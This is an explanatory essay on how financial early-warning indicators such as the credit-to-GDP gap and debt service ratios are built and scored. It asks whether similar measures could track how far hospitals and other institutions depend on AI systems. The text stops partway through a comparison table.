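# Early-warning indicators for systemic crises and their use for AI dependence

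## What is an early-warning indicator, and what does it mean to depend on AI?

An early-warning indicator is a measure that helps authorities see, years ahead, that a system is becoming vulnerable to a crisis. The best-known indicators come from banking and track how much households and firms owe compared with what they earn, and how fast that burden has grown. A newer worry is that hospitals, payment systems and public offices are coming to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to a degree that nobody will notice until something goes wrong. Whether the same method could detect this dependence is an open question, and answering it takes some knowledge of how the method works in finance, where economists have had decades to try it.

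### Systemic crises and the bodies that watch for them

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a financial system as allowing households and businesses to make payments, borrow, save, invest and insure against risks. A systemic crisis is a breakdown of such services across the whole system, so that even people with no connection to the firms that failed first lose access to them. The failure of one bank is not systemic if its customers can switch to another.

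The banking crises of 2007–2008 are the standard example of a systemic crisis. In the years before, banks in the United States and Europe lent heavily against houses, often to borrowers who could repay only if prices kept rising. They bundled many of the loans into securities and sold them to other banks and funds. When American house prices fell, nobody could say who held the losses. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds because it could no longer value their assets. A month later depositors queued outside the branches of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that had financed itself by borrowing short-term in the markets. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15, 2008, and within days banks in many countries were refusing to lend to one another. Sound companies struggled to borrow, governments put public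 money into banks, and a year later one in ten American workers was unemployed.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, traces systemic financial risk to five sources. Four are easy to find in the crisis of 2007–2008: leverage (large debts relative to capital), liquidity mismatch (funding long-term loans with short-term borrowing, as Northern Rock did), common exposures (many firms holding the same assets) and interconnectedness. The fifth, lack of substitutability, means that a service has so few suppliers that users cannot replace one that fails. It played a smaller part in the mortgage crisis but is the closest of the five to the worry about dependence on AI.

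Before 2007 supervisors mostly examined banks one at a time. This can miss risks to the whole system, because a bank can look safe on its own while doing the same thing as every other bank, and a bank that sells assets to protect itself lowers their price for everyone else who holds them. For this reason, a public body called a macroprudential authority is responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole. In Britain this is the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes the committee's job as identifying risks to financial stability and agreeing on action to keep the system resilient. For example, it can make banks hold more capital while credit is growing fast, so that they can absorb larger losses when the boom ends.

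### What an indicator can show

A vulnerability is a weakness that builds up over years, such as debt that borrowers can afford only while interest rates stay low. A trigger is the event that turns the weakness into a crisis. The trigger need not be large. The fall in technology shares between 2000 and 2002 destroyed several trillion dollars of American wealth without causing a banking crisis. The first losses on American mortgages were far smaller, but they led to one because the financial system had too much debt to absorb them.

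A milder case occurred in the autumn of 2026, when conflict in the Middle East, doubts about government debt and swings in AI companies' expected earnings unsettled markets. The Bank of England found that vulnerabilities its committee had already identified made some of the price moves larger. Hedge funds, which often borrow heavily to hold government bonds, appear to have added to the rise in French borrowing costs as they cut back their positions. But little of this spread to other markets, and no crisis followed.

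Early-warning indicators use statistics to detect vulnerabilities to a crisis, since the events that trigger one are mostly impossible to foresee. *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a 2018 study by Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, explains the reasoning. In a financial boom, the appetite for risk is high and asset prices and credit rise sharply. This creates the conditions for later distress, but while the boom lasts it is hard to tell from healthy growth. An indicator such as the credit-to-GDP gap (the ratio of private credit to national output, minus its long-run trend) gives authorities a rule for deciding when credit has grown too much.

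These indicators do not forecast when a crisis will come. Aldasoro and colleagues count a warning as correct if a crisis breaks out at any time in the following three years, and they consider anything more exact unrealistic. The credit-to-GDP gap tends to give its first signal five to seven years ahead, which their scoring treats as a false alarm even though the weakness was real. Sometimes the boom fades without a crisis. The European Central Bank (ECB) likewise describes the purpose of its stability reports as identifying vulnerabilities and explaining how the system would probably fare under adverse shocks.

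Early-warning indicators also differ from measures of stress already under way. When banks stopped trusting one another in August 2007, the interest rate on loans between them jumped. A central bank needs that rate to decide whether to lend emergency cash, but the jump comes too late for prevention because banks need time to build up capital. Aldasoro and colleagues note that even a signal in the last year before a crisis may leave no time for major preventive steps. A good indicator therefore has to rise while everything still seems to be going well, when people are least inclined to believe it.

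### Heavy use and dependence

AI dependence here means the degree to which important functions would fail, or people would be unable to correct them, if the AI systems performing them stopped, made errors or changed. How often people use those systems is a separate matter.

Doctors have taken up AI quickly, but widespread use does not necessarily mean dependence. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) puts adoption among physicians at 81 percent, citing the American Medical Association's 2026 survey. One common tool is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. Suppose every doctor in a hospital uses one and it stops working one morning. The doctors would finish late because they would have to type their notes themselves, as they did a few years earlier. But patients would still be treated and their records would still be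 kept, so the hospital depends only slightly on the scribe even though every doctor uses it.

Now suppose that the same hospital, after five good years, has shortened its appointments to match the time the scribe saves, let its typists go and hired young doctors who have never written a full note unaided. The share of doctors using the tool has not changed, but the same Monday outage now forces the hospital to cancel clinics. It has lost its fallback capacity, the proven ability to carry on a function without the AI system that normally performs it. The ability must be proven because a paper procedure that nobody has rehearsed may not work.

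Errors can be harder to notice than an outage. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that the tools can make mistakes in clinical documentation that are hard to detect and may lead to medical errors and lawsuits. If a scribe leaves out an allergy, the hospital keeps running and the next doctor prescribes from an incomplete record. Spare typists don't help, because nobody knows they are needed. Catching such errors takes people who still read the notes closely and know enough medicine to see what is wrong. A change in the system can cause the same problem, for instance when a supplier updates the software and the new version summarizes symptoms differently.

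Dependence can also be high where use is rare. Few people would directly use an AI system that governed an energy grid or a telecom network, but Cecchetti and colleagues point out that its failure could paralyze digital payments and trading platforms and quickly become a financial crisis. The usual statistics would miss this dependence because they count users. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20 percent of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, some 6.5 percentage points more than the year before (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026), but this figure doesn't measure how many of those firms could manage without AI.

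On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini were practically unavailable for some hours, according to the Slovenian news report *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (Monitor, 2026). Anthropic's Claude models slowed sharply at 15:23 Slovenian time, and the company had a fix in place at 18:16. OpenAI's trouble with ChatGPT lasted from 16:43 to 18:55. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) counts more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from American users alone. Monitor observed with some surprise that the world did not stop. This is decent evidence that heavy use had not yet turned into acute dependence, at least for interruptions of about three hours. A week-long outage might have gone differently, and the episode doesn't show what happens when the services keep running but give wrong answers.

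A tally of such outages measures trouble that has already arrived, as the interbank interest rate did in August 2007, so it is not an early-warning indicator. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports one such tally by the network-testing company Ookla, based on American fault reports on the website Downdetector. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever one service drew more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Part of the rise may come from the method, because the median covers the whole period and a service that gains users quickly will draw more complaints toward the end of it. An outage could trigger a crisis, but the vulnerability is the lost ability to work without AI, as in a hospital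 whose staff can no longer write their own notes.

That vulnerability may grow in good times, as debt does. Cecchetti and colleagues list overreliance among the features of AI that can add to systemic risk, because when a system performs well, people come to trust it too much, take more risks and oversee it less. They also mention that people could one day rely completely on AI, which could bring a loss of human control and "extreme societal dependency".

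### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most far-reaching version of this concern, the hypothesis that people may lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. On this account, economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither could run without people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to what its citizens want. Losses in one area then weaken people's influence in the others, until the process becomes effectively irreversible.

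Unlike a banking crisis, this needs no trigger. No service has to fail, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that output could grow rapidly while people continue to lose influence. They argue for this loss of influence but do not measure it. In their figures, labor's share of American national income holds at around 60 percent for over a century, so by that measure the process had not visibly begun. Their claim that institutions serve human interests because they need human participation is also open to dispute, since laws and habits might outlast the economic need for workers. Still, the hypothesis is why a definition of AI dependence has to include functions that people can no longer correct, as well as functions that stop.

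### Dependence on AI and exposure to AI companies

Much of what financial authorities now publish about AI concerns the money that investors and lenders could lose on AI companies, rather than dependence on AI. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the financing of AI investment had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and made it more likely that stress in one part of the financial system would spread to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank estimates the largest technology companies' bond issues for AI at more than $305 billion for the year. That is over twice the previous year's amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

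If those bonds and the companies' shares lost half their value tomorrow, pension funds and insurers would lose money, but the hospital's scribe would go on drafting notes. A financially healthy provider can still have an outage or release a faulty update. Each risk can make the other worse, since a bankrupt provider may switch off its service, but they need to be measured differently. Central banks already treat them separately. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) classes heavy reliance on a few outside providers as an operational risk and discusses the valuations and debts of AI firms elsewhere. The Bank of England also warns separately about the common technologies and providers that connect financial firms.

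Authorities can partly rely on existing indicators to track financial exposure to AI. Company bonds are part of private credit, so a borrowing boom in AI adds to the credit-to-GDP gap. The gap is of limited use here, however, because $305 billion is only about 1 percent of annual American output and credit measures exclude share prices. No comparable indicator exists for dependence on AI services themselves.

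Economists choose financial indicators and their warning thresholds by studying past crises, which are few. Aldasoro and colleagues had 30 to work with for the credit-to-GDP gap. When they compared four indicators on the same data, they had 19 crises, and 12 of those came from the 2007–2008 wave. They ask readers to treat the results with caution for that reason. AI dependence has no past crises to study, and there is not even agreement on what would count as one. Which measures of AI dependence could authorities build the way they build financial indicators, and how could anyone find out whether they work before the first crisis?

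## How is the credit-to-GDP gap built and judged?

### Why credit should boom before a crisis

The credit-to-GDP gap comes from an old argument, made by the American economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, that banking crises grow out of good times. Suppose house prices have risen for several years. A family whose house has risen in value from $200,000 to $260,000 can borrow more against it, and banks are willing to lend because few recent loans have gone bad. The new loans pay for more house purchases, which push prices up again and make further lending look safe.

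Minsky was interested in how borrowers change during a boom. At first, most can pay interest and principal out of their income. Later, more of them can pay only the interest and must take out a new loan when the old one falls due. Eventually, some cannot even pay the interest unless the house or share they bought keeps gaining value. By then, a halt in price rises is enough to start trouble. When prices fall, the debts stay the same size. Borrowers sell, banks take losses and lend less, and prices fall further.

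Claudio Borio and other economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) call this sequence of expansion and contraction the financial cycle. *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises* (Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine, 2021) lists the features that Borio ascribes to the cycle: it is most simply described by credit to households and companies, it is much longer than the business cycle of growth and recession, and its peaks tend to fall close to the start of banking crises. Because the cycle is so long, a country's debt can keep building up through a recession and a recovery, and an authority that watches only economic growth can easily miss the build-up.

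The credit-to-GDP gap has better support from history than from theory. Aldasoro and colleagues concede that economists have done little formal modelling of the financial cycle and have no agreed measure of it. Fast credit growth can also be healthy, for instance when a country gets its first proper mortgage market. But credit measures of this kind have tended to rise before banking crises since at least the 1870s. There is no reason to expect an indicator of credit booms to rise before crises that start in another way, as when a government cannot pay its debts and brings down the banks that lent to it.

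### From the ratio to the signal

Building the gap takes four steps. An analyst first adds up everything that households and non-financial companies owe in bank loans and bonds, to lenders at home and abroad, and divides the total by a year's national output. If they owe $1.5 trillion in a country that produces $1 trillion a year, the ratio is 150 percent. The total covers more than domestic bank lending because other lenders have grown in importance since the 1980s, and because total credit gave better warnings in earlier work cited by Beltran and colleagues. It excludes debts between banks. It also excludes government debt, because that tends to rise after a crisis begins, when tax receipts fall and rescues cost money. The BIS calculates its gaps and its debt service ratios from the same borrowing figures, according to its *About credit statistics*.

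The ratio alone is a poor warning. It differs between countries for harmless reasons, and in many of them it has drifted upward for decades as more people gained access to loans. The second step is therefore to estimate a slow-moving trend that stands for this harmless drift. The usual tool is the Hodrick-Prescott filter, named after two American economists. Write y for the ratio in each quarter t and τ for the trend. The filter picks the trend that makes the following sum as small as possible:

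Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first part grows as the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows as the trend's slope changes from one quarter to the next. λ (lambda) sets the weight on the second part. If λ is zero, the trend matches the data exactly and the gap is always zero. If λ is very large, the trend becomes a straight line.

The gap responds when credit starts to rise faster. If credit rises by the same number of points every year, a straight line fits it perfectly and both parts of the sum are zero, so the gap is zero however high the debt has climbed.

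Economists usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle. BIS researchers use 400,000 for credit because they assume that financial cycles last about four times as long as business cycles. Under the scaling rule they use, λ rises with the fourth power of the cycle's length, and 1,600 × 4⁴ is 409,600. Banco de España (2019) matches λ values of 25,000, 125,000 and 400,000 to credit cycles of roughly 15, 20 and 30 years.

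The trend may use only past data. To find the gap for the first quarter of 2006, the analyst runs the filter on figures up to that quarter and keeps only the last point of the trend. For the next quarter, the analyst adds one observation and runs the filter again. Together, these end points form a one-sided trend. The method uses only past data because an authority deciding in 2006 had only the figures available then. The fall in credit after 2008 would change a trend fitted to the whole record, so a test on that trend would use information nobody had in 2006. Karagedikli and Rummel (2020) calculated the weights that the one-sided filter places on earlier observations and found high weights on data up to ten years old.

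The third step is to subtract the trend from the ratio, which gives the gap in percentage points of GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues put China's gap at 16.7 in June 2017 and Spain's at minus 50.7. The last step is to choose a threshold. The signal is on when the gap is above it and off otherwise. With a threshold of 9, China's signal was on and Spain's was off.

Spain's figure shows the drawback of such a stiff trend. Spanish credit soared before 2008 and pulled the trend up with it, and the trend stayed high for years after the boom collapsed. Credit would then have had to rise by almost 60 percentage points of GDP relative to its trend to trigger a signal. Galán, in *Measuring credit-to-GDP gaps. The Hodrick-Prescott filter revisited*, objects that such large negative gaps misstate a country's position in the financial cycle. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP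 gap*, recalibrated λ on nearly 150 years of data from 15 countries and got a value much lower than 400,000, which would let the trend fall sooner.

Other critics reject the Hodrick-Prescott filter itself. The econometrician James Hamilton argues that it puts spurious movements into the data. Beltran and colleagues compared five ways of separating trend from cycle and let the smoothness of each vary. The filter and a Bayesian model did best overall on the crises used for fitting, so the objection does not rule out the method, though the ranking changes on crises left out of the fitting. The standard version of the gap owes some of its standing to bank regulation. In *Mind the Basel gap*, Jylhä and Lof (2022) call it the Basel gap because the international banking rules that regulators negotiate in Basel make it a basis for setting extra capital.

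### Debt service and property prices

Households and firms default when they cannot make their payments, and the stock of debt is only one thing that determines the size of those payments. The debt service ratio measures them directly, as interest and repayments due divided by income. Since most countries do not record repayments, economists estimate them from the amount of debt, its remaining life and the average interest rate, much as a bank works out the instalments on a mortgage:

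debt service ratio = (debt ÷ income) × i ÷ [1 − (1 + i)⁻ˢ]

Here i is the interest rate and s the number of years left. A household that owes three times its annual income over 25 years pays about 19 percent of that income at an interest rate of 4 percent, and almost 26 percent at 7 percent. Its debt is the same in both cases, so the credit-to-GDP gap would not move in a country full of such households. For the same reason, the debt service ratio may give better warning where debt has risen too steadily to open a gap. Normal levels differ between countries, so the early-warning indicator is the ratio minus the country's average over the previous 20 years. The BIS publishes the ratio for the whole private sector and, for fewer countries, for households alone.

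The property price gap compares inflation-adjusted house prices with their one-sided trend. House prices matter in a credit boom because houses are the main collateral for household debt. The problem with using them as a warning on their own is that they tend to slow or fall before a crisis, which closes the gap when the danger is greatest. An official who sees prices flatten cannot tell whether this is a welcome correction or the start of a crisis.

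### Counting hits and false alarms

A threshold turns each indicator into a series of yes-or-no signals, which economists can then compare with what happened. The method began with crises in exchange rates. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, treated an indicator above its threshold as a warning of a currency crisis in the next 24 months and set thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart brought the approach to banking crises in 1999. Every observation falls into one of four boxes:

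| | Crisis begins within the horizon | No crisis within the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Signal on | A: correct signal | B: false alarm |
| Signal off | C: missed crisis | D: correct silence |

The share of crises correctly predicted is A ÷ (A + C). The false-alarm rate is B ÷ (B + D), the share of quiet periods in which the signal was on. The noise-to-signal ratio divides the false-alarm rate by the share predicted:

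noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

An indicator that signals at random does so equally often before crises and in quiet times, so it scores 1, or 100 percent. A perfect indicator scores 0.

All these numbers depend on the threshold. Raising it removes false alarms but eventually misses crises. To judge an indicator without choosing one threshold, economists try all of them and plot the share of crises predicted against the false-alarm rate. The area under that curve, called the AUC, equals the chance that the indicator was higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter than in a randomly chosen quiet one, so a useless indicator scores 0.5.

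An authority still has to pick a threshold. Simply minimising the noise-to-signal ratio tends to select a threshold so high that it almost never gives a signal, which avoids false alarms but misses most crises. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore follow an earlier BIS paper and minimise the ratio only among thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises. That two-thirds minimum is a convention and isn't derived from theory.

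Britain illustrates the choice of threshold. The data cover its gap from 1980 and include crises in 1991 and 2007. A threshold of 9 catches both crises, because the gap was above 9 at some point in the three years before each, but it also gives false alarms in other years. Raising the threshold to as much as 11.5 removes some of these false alarms and still catches both crises. Above 11.5, the gap before 2007 no longer reaches the threshold, and the share of crises caught drops from 100 to 50 percent. Lowering the threshold below 9 only adds false alarms, because both crises are already caught.

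A British official with only this record would set the threshold at about 11.5, just low enough to include 2007. That number would depend on how high credit rose before a single crisis, and it would miss a slightly smaller boom next time. Two crises also allow only three possible scores: none, half or all. Aldasoro and colleagues avoid the problem by pooling countries and using the same threshold, 9, for all of them. But this threshold ignores whatever is particular to Britain, such as its unusually large financial sector.

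### How the indicators scored

The table shows Aldasoro and colleagues' results, using the longest data available for each indicator. The last column is the share of quiet periods with a false alarm, calculated by multiplying the noise-to-signal ratio by the share of crises caught.

| Indicator | Threshold | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household debt service ratio | 1.4 points above its average | 13 of 19 (68.4%) | 18.7% | 12.8% |
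| Total debt service ratio | 1.8 points above its average | 19 of 28 (67.9%) | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 9 points | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 25.7% | 20.6% |
| Foreign lending relative to output | 34% growth in three years | 21 of 29 (72.4%) | 27.3% | 19.8% |

The credit-to-GDP gap signalled the largest share of crises but gave a false alarm in about one in five quiet quarters. Some of these false alarms were real warnings that came too early to count. The household debt service ratio had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio but missed six of 19 crises.

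The ranking is fragile because there are so few crises. One more hit or miss moves the household ratio's score by more than five points. By the standard formula for proportions, 24 hits out of 30 are compatible with a true rate between about 61 and 92 percent. Even that range assumes the 30 crises were independent, when many were part of the same worldwide collapse in 2007–2008. The thresholds did, however, stay the same when the researchers used only the 19 crises for which they had all four indicators. The household ratio also passed its threshold before four of the six crises that came before 2000, so its score does not come entirely from the American mortgage crisis and the crises related to it.

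The 80 percent also covers only selected crises. Aldasoro and colleagues left out crises imported from abroad, including Switzerland's in 2008, because Swiss banks lost their money largely on foreign assets. This makes sense for an indicator of domestic booms. But losses on foreign loans hurt a bank's customers as much as losses on domestic ones, and an authority that reads the 80 percent as its chance of being warned about any banking crisis will be too confident.

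Combining credit with property prices gives better results than using either alone. The composite indicator signals when a debt measure is above its threshold and the property price gap was above 11 at some point in the previous 12 quarters. The rule looks back because house prices fall early, so requiring both measures to be high at the same time would switch the signal off late in the boom.

| Debt measure, combined with property prices | Threshold | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio | False-alarm rate |
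|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt service ratio | 0.4 points | 66.7% | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| Household debt service ratio | 0.5 points | 68.8% | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| Foreign lending relative to output | 19% | 70.0% | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 4 points | 68.2% | 20.9% | 14.3% |

The debt thresholds are lower than before because a housing boom is already evidence of trouble, so less debt is needed to justify a warning. For the total debt service ratio, the false-alarm rate falls by about half and the share of crises caught hardly changes. The credit-to-GDP gap improves less, because its share of crises caught drops from 80 to 68 percent while its false-alarm rate falls by less than a third. Each row shows the best of many thresholds tried on the same few crises, which makes the composite look slightly better than it is.

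### What a warning does to the odds

An official who sees the gap pass 9 wants to know what share of these signals are followed by a crisis. The statement "The gap gave a signal before 80 percent of crises" instead gives the share of crises that were preceded by a signal. The two shares can be far apart when crises are rare.

Suppose that, of 1,000 quarters drawn from many countries, 100 fall in the three years before a crisis and 900 do not. Without an indicator, the chance that a crisis will follow a given quarter within three years is 10 percent. An indicator that is on in 80 percent of the pre-crisis quarters and 20.6 percent of the others gives 80 correct signals and about 185 false ones, so a crisis follows about 30 percent of its signals. The indicator is off in 20 pre-crisis quarters and about 715 others, so the chance of a crisis after no signal is just under 3 percent.

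The general rule is short. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and by Bayes' theorem

odds of a crisis after a signal = odds before the signal ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

If one quarter in ten is pre-crisis, the odds before the signal are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Dividing by 0.257 gives odds of 0.432, which is again a 30 percent chance. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting chances.

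| Chance of a crisis before the signal | After a signal from the credit-to-GDP gap | After a signal from the household debt service ratio | After a signal from the total debt service ratio with property prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 22% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 37% | 48% |
| 20% | 49% | 57% | 68% |

The share of quarters that precede a crisis matters as much as the quality of the indicator, and specialists can overlook it too. Aldasoro and colleagues at one point describe a noise-to-signal ratio of roughly 20 percent as one false signal for every five correct ones, which is true only if pre-crisis quarters are as common as quiet ones. If a tenth of quarters are pre-crisis, the household debt service ratio gives about 17 false signals for every ten correct ones.

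They warn against this confusion elsewhere in the same article and offer the rule of thumb that the likelihood of a crisis is around 50 percent once an indicator passes its threshold. For the odds to be even after a signal, the odds before it must have equalled the noise-to-signal ratio. That ratio is 0.257 for the credit-to-GDP gap, which implies a starting probability of about 20 percent. One calendar quarter in five would therefore have to lie within three years of a crisis.

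A probability close to 50 percent is hard to reconcile with the data. Thirty crises have at most 360 pre-crisis quarters in total. The data cover 42 countries and territories, many of them for 150 quarters. If every series ran that long, pre-crisis quarters would make up less than 6 percent of the total, and a signal would mean a 19 percent chance of crisis. If missing data and the exclusion of the years after crises removed half the quarters, the chance would be 33 percent.

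The most likely explanation is how signals are counted. The gap moves slowly and can stay above its threshold for years. Suppose it passes 9 six years before a crisis and stays there until the crisis. Counting each quarter separately gives 12 false alarms followed by 12 correct signals, while counting the whole episode gives one early but correct warning. An estimate of 50 percent may well be fair for episodes but too high for single quarters.

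The published scores also mix the two ways of counting. A crisis counts as caught if the gap was above 9 in any of the 12 quarters before it, while the false-alarm rate is a share of all quiet quarters. Applying Bayes' theorem requires both rates to use the same unit. If the gap was typically above 9 in only nine of the 12 quarters before the crises it caught, 60 percent of pre-crisis quarters would have a signal and the noise-to-signal ratio would be 34 percent. That would lower the 33 percent above to about 27 percent.

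Beltran and colleagues score signals differently. Once the gap passes the threshold, their signal stays on for two years, because they assume an authority would act on the first warning and then wait to see the effect. They also ignore signals in the first ten years of each country's record and in the two years after a crisis begins, when the data are erratic. Their choices and the BIS's are both sensible, but the same movements in credit score differently under each. Aldasoro and colleagues consider the 50 percent figure much less reliable than their thresholds, because it depends heavily on which crises are in the sample. A cautious official might conclude that a signal makes a crisis several times more likely, but that after any given quarter with a signal, a crisis within three years is still less likely than not.

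### Timing, stability and ease of interpretation

An indicator needs more than a good score to be useful. *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, an early BIS draft by Drehmann and Juselius (2012), starts from what a macroprudential authority has to do with the warning. The first requirement is that the warning come early enough to act on, since banks get a year to comply with a higher capital requirement, the statistics arrive late, and officials usually watch a development for some time before they act. The draft puts the shortest useful lead at one year in one passage and at one and a half to two years in another. It considers a warning more than five years ahead too early. Booms are popular, and an authority that spends years restraining one without visible results will lose the argument to people who say that this time is different.

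An indicator must also be stable. Officials change policy gradually and prefer to respond to movements that persist, so an indicator that flickers between on and off is of little help even if it is right on average. It also should not become less accurate as a crisis approaches. To check this, economists compute the AUC separately for each quarter before a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues find that the AUC of the credit-to-GDP gap stays between 0.75 and 0.81 over the whole three years before a crisis, while that of the total debt service ratio rises from 0.69 three years ahead to 0.84 in the last quarter. The AUC of property prices reaches 0.72 two years ahead but then falls to 0.43, no better than a coin toss, so property prices serve only as a supporting condition.

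*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), which Drehmann and Juselius released a year after the draft, similarly found that the credit-to-GDP gap works best at long horizons and the debt service ratio at short ones. In the draft, they had described both indicators as close to perfect forecasts, based on 25 crises in 27 economies. The later scores of around 0.8 are good but far from perfect.

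The last requirement is that people can understand the indicator. Officials tend to ignore a warning they cannot explain, particularly one that would require them to curb a boom. Beltran and colleagues mention an index that combines 17 to 30 data series for each country and is considerably more accurate than the credit-to-GDP gap. But accounts and statistics differ so much between countries that nobody can compare the index's values across borders, and a formula with many parts can fit 30 past crises by chance. A large credit-to-GDP gap means that borrowing has grown much faster than usual for several years, which a finance minister can grasp in a minute.

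### Weighing missed crises against false alarms

The number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more crisis depends on what each mistake costs. In Drehmann and Juselius's simple model of this decision, an authority either makes banks build up capital or leaves them alone, and a crisis either comes or does not. Let K be the cost of a crisis, R the cost of the regulation and α the share of the crisis cost that the extra capital prevents.

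| | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No extra capital | 0 | K |
| Extra capital | R | (1 − α)K + R |

Acting costs R whether or not a crisis comes and saves αK if one does, where K is the cost of a crisis and α is the share of that cost that acting prevents. The authority should therefore act when the chance of a crisis is greater than R ÷ αK. In a hypothetical case where a crisis costs 20 percent of a year's output, extra capital prevents a quarter of that loss and the regulation costs half a percent of a year's output, the threshold is 10 percent. A signal that raises the chance of a crisis to 30 percent then justifies acting. If the capital prevents only a twentieth of the loss, the threshold rises to 50 percent and the same signal is not enough.

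The best threshold follows from the same costs. Lowering it a little catches more crises and causes more false alarms, and the authority should stop where the two balance. On the curve of crises caught against false alarms, with p as the chance of a crisis before any signal, that is the point where

slope of the curve = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [R ÷ (αK − R)]

The right-hand side is large when crises are rare and regulation is costly. The authority should then choose a point on the steep part of the curve, where the threshold is high and false alarms are few. When crises are frequent or very expensive, the threshold should be low. If the indicator were worthless, no threshold would help, and the authority would either always require the capital or never require it, depending on the average costs and benefits.

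Nobody knows the costs of missed crises and false alarms well. Drehmann and Juselius cite simulations in which realistic values for these costs justified almost any attitude, from caring only about missed crises to caring only about false alarms. They therefore prefer the AUC, which does not require anyone to state the costs. However, the AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that would keep the alarm on most of the time, so an indicator can score higher because of how it performs at thresholds no authority would ever use.

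The rule of catching two thirds of crises sets a threshold without weighing the harm of missed crises against that of false alarms, and other rules give quite different thresholds. When Aldasoro and colleagues require the credit-to-GDP gap to catch 90 percent of crises, the threshold falls from 9 to 4. They publish both, marking gaps between 4 and 9 as amber and larger gaps as red. Japan's gap of 7.6 in June 2017 was amber. Beltran and colleagues find that an authority with a strong dislike of false alarms should wait until the gap reaches 12 to 14. Such an authority would not act on a gap of 10, which Aldasoro and colleagues would mark red.

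## How well have these indicators predicted crises they were not fitted to?

### In-sample and out-of-sample tests

Suppose a British official had to set a threshold for the credit-to-GDP gap in 2004. The record then contained one crisis, in 1991, and the gap had risen above 11.5 before it. An official who wanted as few false alarms as possible would have chosen the highest threshold that still caught 1991, and would then have missed 2007. A threshold of 11.5 catches both crises, but the official would have needed to know about both to choose it.

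An in-sample test hides this problem, because researchers choose the threshold on the same crises they use to score it. Aldasoro and colleagues published scores from such a test. An out-of-sample test uses crises that played no part in choosing the indicator or its threshold. Beltran and colleagues also run an intermediate test, which they call pseudo-out-of-sample. They calculate the gap for each quarter from earlier data only, as an authority would have had to do, but choose the threshold and the smoothness of the trend on the whole record up to 2018.

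Even a strict test involves some hindsight. Economists who now test whether credit predicted the 2007–2008 crisis may be studying credit because of that crisis. This is less of a concern for the credit-to-GDP gap than for most indicators, because BIS researchers were already proposing it in 2002.

### Which countries would have a crisis in 2007–2008?

Beltran and colleagues have data on 39 banking crises in 33 countries, 28 in advanced economies and 11 in emerging ones. For their out-of-sample test, they calibrated the indicators on data up to 2004 and used them to predict which of 21 advanced economies would have a crisis in 2007–2008. Fourteen did. The table shows the highest value of the standard gap in each country in about the three years before the crisis, along with the usual threshold of 9.

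| | Signal on | Signal off |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis in 2007–2008 | Ireland 57.2, Spain 42.1, Denmark 34.5, Portugal 25.6, Greece 24.4, Sweden 21.9, Britain 11.0, United States 10.4 | Belgium 7.8, France 5.6, Netherlands 3.2, Austria 1.4, Germany −1.7, Switzerland −4.9 |
| No crisis | Australia 17.3, New Zealand 13.6, Italy 12.7, Norway 12.6, Finland 10.7 | Canada 1.6, Japan −17.7 |

The gap signalled eight of the 14 crises (57 percent) and gave false alarms in five of the seven other countries (71 percent). Its noise-to-signal ratio was therefore 1.25, slightly worse than random signals would give. A crisis followed in 62 percent of the countries with a signal and in 75 percent of those without one. With only 21 countries, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the threshold distinguished countries in danger from the rest.

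The size of the gap was somewhat more informative. The six countries with the largest gaps all later had a crisis, so a threshold of 18 would have identified six crises with no false alarms. But nobody in 2004 had a reason to choose 18, and across all possible thresholds the figures in the table give an AUC of only 0.57.

The next table compares five ways of measuring the gap, each calibrated first on data up to 2018 and then on data up to 2004. Hamilton's method measures how far the credit ratio is from a forecast based on its values some years earlier. The growth method measures the change in the ratio over a fixed number of quarters, and the moving-average method measures the ratio's distance from its recent average.

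| Method | Crises caught, calibration to 2018 | Crises caught, calibration to 2004 | False alarms, calibration to 2018 | False alarms, calibration to 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
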